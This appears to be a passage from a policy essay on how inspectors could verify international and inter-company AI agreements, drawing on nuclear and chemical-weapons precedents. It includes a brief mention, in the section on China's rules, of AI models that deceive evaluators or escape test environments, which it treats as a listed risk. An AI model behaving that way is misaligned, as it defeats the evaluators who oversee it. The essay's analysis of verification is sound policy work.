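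The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) found that North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access that the agreement required. This finding needed no proof of hidden plutonium. The report separately found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, or tell whether the amount of plutonium involved was grams or kilograms. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that in November Blix was still careful to say that the agency had not accused North Korea of diverting material. About a decade later, the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* described the country as in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993.

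A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent companies rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's unlisted server holds the disputed logs. If a guilty company would refuse entry 80% of the time, and an innocent one with secrets to protect would refuse 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 50%. If Larkfield also turns down a reasonable alternative, such as a search by the referee alone, the chance should rise further, because an innocent company would have less reason to refuse that.

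The penalty for refusing inspectors should exceed what a guilty company expects to lose by admitting them. If a confirmed breach costs Larkfield $100 million and inspectors catch 90% of breaches, a guilty Larkfield expects to lose $90 million by admitting them. It will therefore refuse if the penalty for refusing is $20 million, but not if the penalty is more than $90 million. An innocent company would rarely pay this penalty, since admitting inspectors costs it an expected $5 million in false alarms plus whatever its secrets are worth.

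### What each kind of inspector can make happen

| | Its own powers | What it needs from others | How the inspected party can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluator | Publish, or leave and explain why | Customers, investors or a regulator who act on the report | End the arrangement |
| Licensed auditor | Withhold or qualify its approval, and recommend a fix | A regulator, for any penalty | Hire a different auditor next year |
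| Regulator | Fine, order changes, or restrict a product, as the law allows | Courts, if the developer appeals | Litigate and lobby |
| Treaty body | Declare a breach, suspend a state's rights, recommend sanctions | States willing to impose them | Use a veto, or withdraw |

Neither a voluntary evaluator nor an auditor can force Larkfield to open a server. The evaluator can publish its findings within days if its mandate protects its right to do so, and the report may put enough pressure on the developer when customers have alternatives. An auditor's refusal to approve matters more if the developer can't operate without approval.

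A regulator can penalize a developer, but the maximum penalty varies widely between laws. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $36 million that retraining would cost Larkfield. The EU's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

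Treaty bodies have the widest range of consequences available but the most trouble imposing them. The OPCW confirmed that attackers had used the nerve agent Novichok against Sergey Skripal in 2018 and Navalny in 2020, but Meduza judges that the findings had very little effect. Russia can veto binding measures in the Security Council. The OPCW's members did suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021, and restored them after the change of government. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed the restoration in its October 2026 *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

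MIRI's draft goes much further. The Executive Council could make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could also sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The Council would review the attack only afterwards and by consensus, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. At the rates assumed above, an attack based on a single alarm would hit an innocent target almost three times out of four. A state that has blocked inspections on its own soil also makes it harder for its rival to find out that an alarm was false, which is the strongest reason to change the voting rule.

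### Signs that an inspection has become a formality

Inspections can continue for years after they have stopped finding anything. Several signs are visible from outside:

- The inspectors never raise an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, even an honest company should get one about every 20 periods. Sixty periods without one would happen only about 5% of the time, so the inspectors are either unusually accurate or not looking hard.
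- Hosts haven't made the practical arrangements. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 member states had not told it where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies for inspection teams.
- The money stops. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its full share, and planned to pause operations in December.
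- The same discrepancy appears in one report after another, with the same explanation and no new evidence.
- The list of refused requests grows while the conclusion stays the same.
- The developer always knows the date of the visit and which files the inspectors will open.

Those who appoint the inspectors can also test them. The referee could work with one Larkfield engineer to hide ten dummy log files on the company's systems over a year, without telling the inspectors. A team that catches 90% of such files should find about nine, and would find five or fewer less than 1% of the time. A result that low would be a good reason to replace the team or its methods.

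## How rival states and companies could come to trust the inspectors

Inspectors who find nine of ten dummy files at Larkfield have shown that they are competent, but not that they are impartial. If half of the team came from China, Larkfield's government would worry that those inspectors were stealing secrets. China would worry that American-made measuring equipment gave false results, and might see the agreement as a way to hold its companies back. If the team then visited a Chinese company, the two governments' worries would be reversed.

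States have used five arrangements to reduce such suspicions, usually in combination.

| Arrangement | Suspicion it reduces | Suspicion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal visits | The agreement burdens only one side | The visitors are spies |
| Mixed teams | The inspectors invent or hide findings | Members report privately to their governments |
| Neutral secretariat | The findings serve a rival | States have planted spies in the secretariat |
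| Jointly designed instruments | The equipment favours its maker | Somebody has altered this particular unit |
| Each side's own intelligence | The declared sites are not the only ones | Analysts have missed or misread something |

Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s, combined several of these. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine sites and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries. But Argentina and Brazil had become fairly friendly before they signed, much more so than the United States and the Soviet Union had when they let each other's inspectors move in.

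### Thirteen years outside a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, according to the US government's International Information Programs. The treaty also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

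American inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 missiles, which the treaty banned, left the plant at Votkinsk. This was difficult because the plant also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The inspectors used CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railway wagon, to measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, which was enough to tell the two types apart.

In March 1990 a missile left the plant while the two sides were still arguing about whether CargoScan was ready. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls this a rare low point. US Secretary of State James Baker protested personally, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported fears in Washington that conservative critics would use the episode against new arms treaties. By the end of the month, the two sides had agreed on technical changes that met Soviet concerns and still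 let the machine do what the treaty allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history, and scanning then began.

The dispute ended quickly, partly because the two sides already had a process for handling it. Problems at the plants went first to the two governments and then to a joint commission in Geneva. A December 1989 memorandum had also set out the equipment and procedures for both sites.

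Under the INF Treaty, trust mostly came after the inspections had started. In the history's account of the first year, a man who thought it was up to the Soviets to prove otherwise says, "Everything is suspect." In The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, George Connell, one of the first American commanders at the site, later spoke of his great respect for the Soviet officers he had worked with.

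The treaty also required much less access than most AI proposals do. The resident inspectors watched the gate and measured what came out, but they did not review designs for future missiles.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that INF inspectors could also use physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. For example, measuring the neutrons a missile gives off helped to distinguish one type from another. The paper argues that AI has no comparable way of detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. This is a good objection to an agreement that bans "dangerous" models, but it applies less to one that limits the number of chips or operations, since inspectors can count those.

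### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM depended on governments to lend it experts and pay them. It also depended on governments for intelligence, since Iraq was hiding documents and equipment.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on the Iraqi military, and officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on its teams. These disclosures made Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would expose his security apparatus look reasonable. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not readmit UN weapons inspectors for almost four years.

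The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them anything in return. From November 2002 UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States trusted its own intelligence more than the inspectors and invaded in March 2003. American-led searches after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

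UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM as the UN's weapons inspectorate in Iraq, fixed much of what had made Iraq distrust its predecessor, but Washington still didn't believe its findings. An AI inspectorate would also need the trust of both those it inspects and the governments that receive its findings. It could copy the rule of UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but get none in return. It should also get each government to say beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

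### Inspectors from governments or from institutions

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, to compare different kinds of inspector. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that:

- Treaties between two states use inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time. Only 4.9% use inspectors from an institution, compared with 47.4% for treaties among many states.
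- All ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and other national monitoring are in two-party treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.
- Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as governments that inspect each other.

They recommend a new organisation for a worldwide AI treaty, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring.

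The analysis came out of a two-day workshop. Its 99 mechanisms come from only 33 treaties, so the percentages reflect far fewer than 99 independent decisions. They also show what states chose, but not whether it worked. Still, they suggest that the United States and China would inspect each other if they signed an agreement alone, since nearly all the precedents work that way. A neutral body becomes more useful when dozens of countries join, because they can't all visit one another.

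A neutral body would struggle to recruit. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. Governments could get around the pay gap by lending experts, but some of the experts lent to UNSCOM were spies.

### Whole-lab inspection

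In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), both at the Center for AI Safety, argue that rivals can reach an agreement on AI without waiting for better monitoring technology, which many researchers think is needed first. They propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies with broad physical access. The inspectors could also read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of computing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to the view a company's chief information security officer has.

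The inspectors could then enforce detailed rules. For example, they could check the largest computing jobs for banned research into automated AI development, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or approve training only in certain subjects. None of this would require a new invention. The argument depends on three premises.

**Inspectors' access would reveal breaches.** Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors could review these records with the help of AI, question staff and walk around the data centre.

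Inspectors would achieve little just by walking around the data centre, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Whole-lab inspectors could use the company's own logs, but the company's staff maintain those and a government could order them to lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks audits on four levels, the highest of which is designed to withstand deception. Rivals would most need the highest levels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary site inspection as ready to use now, but reports that *Frontier AI Auditing* considers the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

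One could reply that the chat messages, code, job logs, electricity use and answers of hundreds of employees would all have to fit the same false story. I think this is a strong argument that a large training run would be hard to hide, but a weak one for research. Suppose Larkfield's 20,000 chips run 1,000 jobs a week, and the inspectors check the 50 largest, which take 80% of the chip time. The unchecked 20% of the week's 3.36 million chip-hours is 672,000 chip-hours. A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations hidden in those hours would take about 41 weeks, even with the chips at top speed. But each week's unchecked chip-hours would be more than enough for hundreds of small experiments on better training methods, which a ban on automated AI research would be meant to prevent.

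One view is that secrets leak anyway, so inspectors would take little that a rival couldn't already get. Employees change jobs and publish research, insiders may take bribes, and hackers can get in through software or hardware. These leaks would soon let a rival catch up with any country that raced ahead.

In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of *distilling* American models, which means training on their outputs. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the charge is true, valuable information is leaking. But a firm that had already stolen the weights or training code would have less need to copy outputs, so the most valuable secrets may be leaking more slowly. The country with the lead also has more to lose from opening its files, and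 that loss would continue even if the agreement collapsed a year later.

A worse problem is that inspections could help a rival sabotage the host. Choussat and Khoja say in their proposal that if either country withdrew access, the other could still slow it down by sabotage, for example by poisoning training data or attacking its chips. An inspector who has read the code and toured the data centre would know how to do this. The host would have to treat every visitor as a possible saboteur, much as Iraq did. Restricting inspectors to job records and test results would help, but that would no longer be whole-lab inspection.

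**Hidden projects are hard to run.** Few companies make advanced chips, so inventories and sales records should account for most of these chips. Satellite images and electricity data would help inspectors look for the rest.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives this premise some support by citing an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a hidden site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It notes that this figure comes from a single study and that few researchers have looked at active concealment. A site of that size is also large. At the top speed assumed for Larkfield, 10,000 chips perform 3.6 × 10²² operations an hour and reach 10²⁶ in 116 days, or in about 290 days at 40% of top speed.

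Chip records will probably become less reliable too, because China is trying to replace American chips with its own and would then hold many of the records inspectors need. Each side's intelligence agencies could supply some of the missing information, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the agencies may miss an important advance or mistake normal activity for a threat.

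Whole-lab inspection therefore looks most promising as an emergency measure against very large training runs, when both governments fear AI more than they fear each other. Choussat and Khoja largely accept this condition. They expect political will to appear after a shock, and note that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July for tools to pace AI development internationally. But their comparison with Americans and Russians counting warheads in each other's bases makes lab inspection sound easier than it is, because counting warheads reveals very little about how to build them.

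### Building the instruments together

In their Oxford Martin report, Harack and colleagues rely more on equipment than on people. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. For AI in data centres, states would install simple verification hardware and use the neutral data centre described earlier. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which neither side would want the other to inspect.

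This approach exposes fewer secrets than whole-lab inspection, but it takes years longer, and rivals would then distrust the machines for much of what they would otherwise distrust the inspectors for. The traffic-hashing taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose are one attempt to address that distrust.

Joint design wouldn't prevent all disputes about results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a hash mismatch doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug. If the parties excuse every mismatch as a fault, cheaters can easily escape blame, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The essay therefore proposes that the two sides run the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical. The CargoScan dispute is a reason to do this early, since engineers had to settle it while missiles were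 leaving the factory.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, matters partly because twelve Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. The researchers discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat the three as complementary, so a government can use both inspectors and equipment. They also ask how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust.

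Shih and colleagues caution that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. Neither government has adopted the paper, but it gives officials on both sides a text that their own country's researchers helped write.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The United States wants to reduce some AI risks without giving up its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, asked whether China would pause too. Verification would make a pause easier to accept, because somebody could check that China was pausing too.

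President Xi Jinping says AI must stay under human control and ties safety to shared prosperity. China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Kimmel), a former US diplomat cites an article in which Chinese state media accuses Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

Inspectors could build on China's existing rules. Its regulators can already examine training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. Its latest safety framework, which is only guidance, lists models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments as risks. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a Chinese lab.

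The talks have moved quickly by diplomatic standards but have not reached inspection:

- **May 2024:** Officials held a first round in Geneva. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026:** Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue.
- **September 2026:** They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.
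- **November 2026:** In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The military agreement is hard to verify because an inspector could not easily tell from outside whether a human or a machine had ordered an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

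Even willing leaders would have trouble finding the right officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both the US and China, the people who can test models are not the people with authority. The main American testing centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, and Asia Society blames the channel's reliance on generalist diplomats.

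Commentators disagree about whether the United States and China need to build trust first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects nothing substantive until they have. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that both countries should design continuous, independent checks now, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues for a pact that doesn't require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

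Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He prefers "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer and they exchange methods. Officials would learn from these exchanges whether the other side understood a risk, but not whether it was acting on it.

Cooperation at Votkinsk grew out of inspections that began in suspicion, which supports Dong's view of which comes first. But verification can replace trust only if both sides want an agreement, and the inspections at Votkinsk began after two leaders had already decided to destroy the missiles.

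### Rival companies

Larkfield also has to trust that its inspectors won't help its competitors. Suppose the same organisation inspects Larkfield and a rival called Merrow. Sharing an evaluator helps because few people can do the work and because readers can compare results obtained by the same methods. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Competition law normally allows two companies to hire the same inspector, as they can hire the same accountant. But the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. The legal risk begins if the inspector tells one company that the other will release its model in March, and the first company raises its prices or postpones its own release in response. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a third party.

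An agreement between Larkfield and Merrow to delay their models until both pass a test would be riskier still, even if their real motive were safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers, who had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, settled without admitting guilt.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by having the inspector give each company only its own results and publish findings for everyone at the same time. They can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In 2014 the US competition authorities announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. A similar statement about AI incidents and shared inspectors would take little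 effort. For an agreed slowdown, companies would probably need a law or a government order, so that the state, rather than a group of competitors, sets the terms.

Fear of leaks is harder to address. If one team of ten inspects five developers, one careless member could leak secrets from all five. Separate teams would limit a leak to one company's secrets but might need 50 people, which the field would struggle to supply. A reasonable compromise is to keep separate teams for the training code, where secrets are concentrated, and share the people who check storage systems or compute statistics.

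Software can also reduce what evaluators need to see. Lawfare describes a pilot by OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used *confidential computing*, in which a processor works on data in a sealed area that the processor's owner can't read. Lawfare argues that companies and oversight bodies could use this approach widely today. It would suit model tests better than interviews about why a log is missing.

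The American nuclear power industry went further and let competitors' staff join the inspections. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include employees of other plants. These employees know where to look for problems, and each company has a reason to care about the others' safety because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but they compete much more fiercely than nuclear power companies do. Merrow's engineers could therefore perhaps review Larkfield's backup procedures, but they should not have access to its training code.

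### Small first steps

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps if governments become willing. The United States and China could build such a system in stages, with each stage testing one source of distrust.

| Step | What success would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
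| 1. Define an AI incident and rehearse an alert | Somebody with authority answers the call | Whether that person would tell the truth in a crisis |
| 2. Test the same freely downloadable model in both countries | The two sides get similar results and interpret them alike | How either side tests its secret models |
| 3. Design a network tap together and let both sides attack it | Engineers from both countries trust the design | Whether each installed unit matches it |
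| 4. Swap inspectors at one ordinary data centre each, with planted discrepancies | Mixed teams can find problems without taking secrets | Whether a frontier company would cooperate as well |
| 5. Check one claim at one frontier company in each country | Inspectors can confirm something that matters | Everything outside that claim |

The first step requires drafting detailed rules. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes phasing in a coordinating group with technical and industry representatives, which would also review incidents afterwards.

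The second could build on unofficial talks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on what the terms mean. Shared definitions matter when two teams disagree about whether a model "passed". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose keeping such exchanges technical and leaving out export controls.

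In the third step, the engineers should measure false alarms before they try to catch anyone. If 300 honest trials produce no alarm, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for 300 transcripts. If the trials produce 15 alarms, the two sides can work out the causes before anyone has been accused.

The fourth has a precedent in the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which also serve as a warning. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, describes how Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, led an effort to help China keep its weapons secure. The exchanges stopped at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. An ordinary data centre is a good place to start because it holds little whose theft would be serious enough to end the programme.

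The fifth step should use a claim as narrow as the CargoScan measurement, such as the number of chips in one building or whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December and could agree there on the first two steps, which require neither side to open a building.
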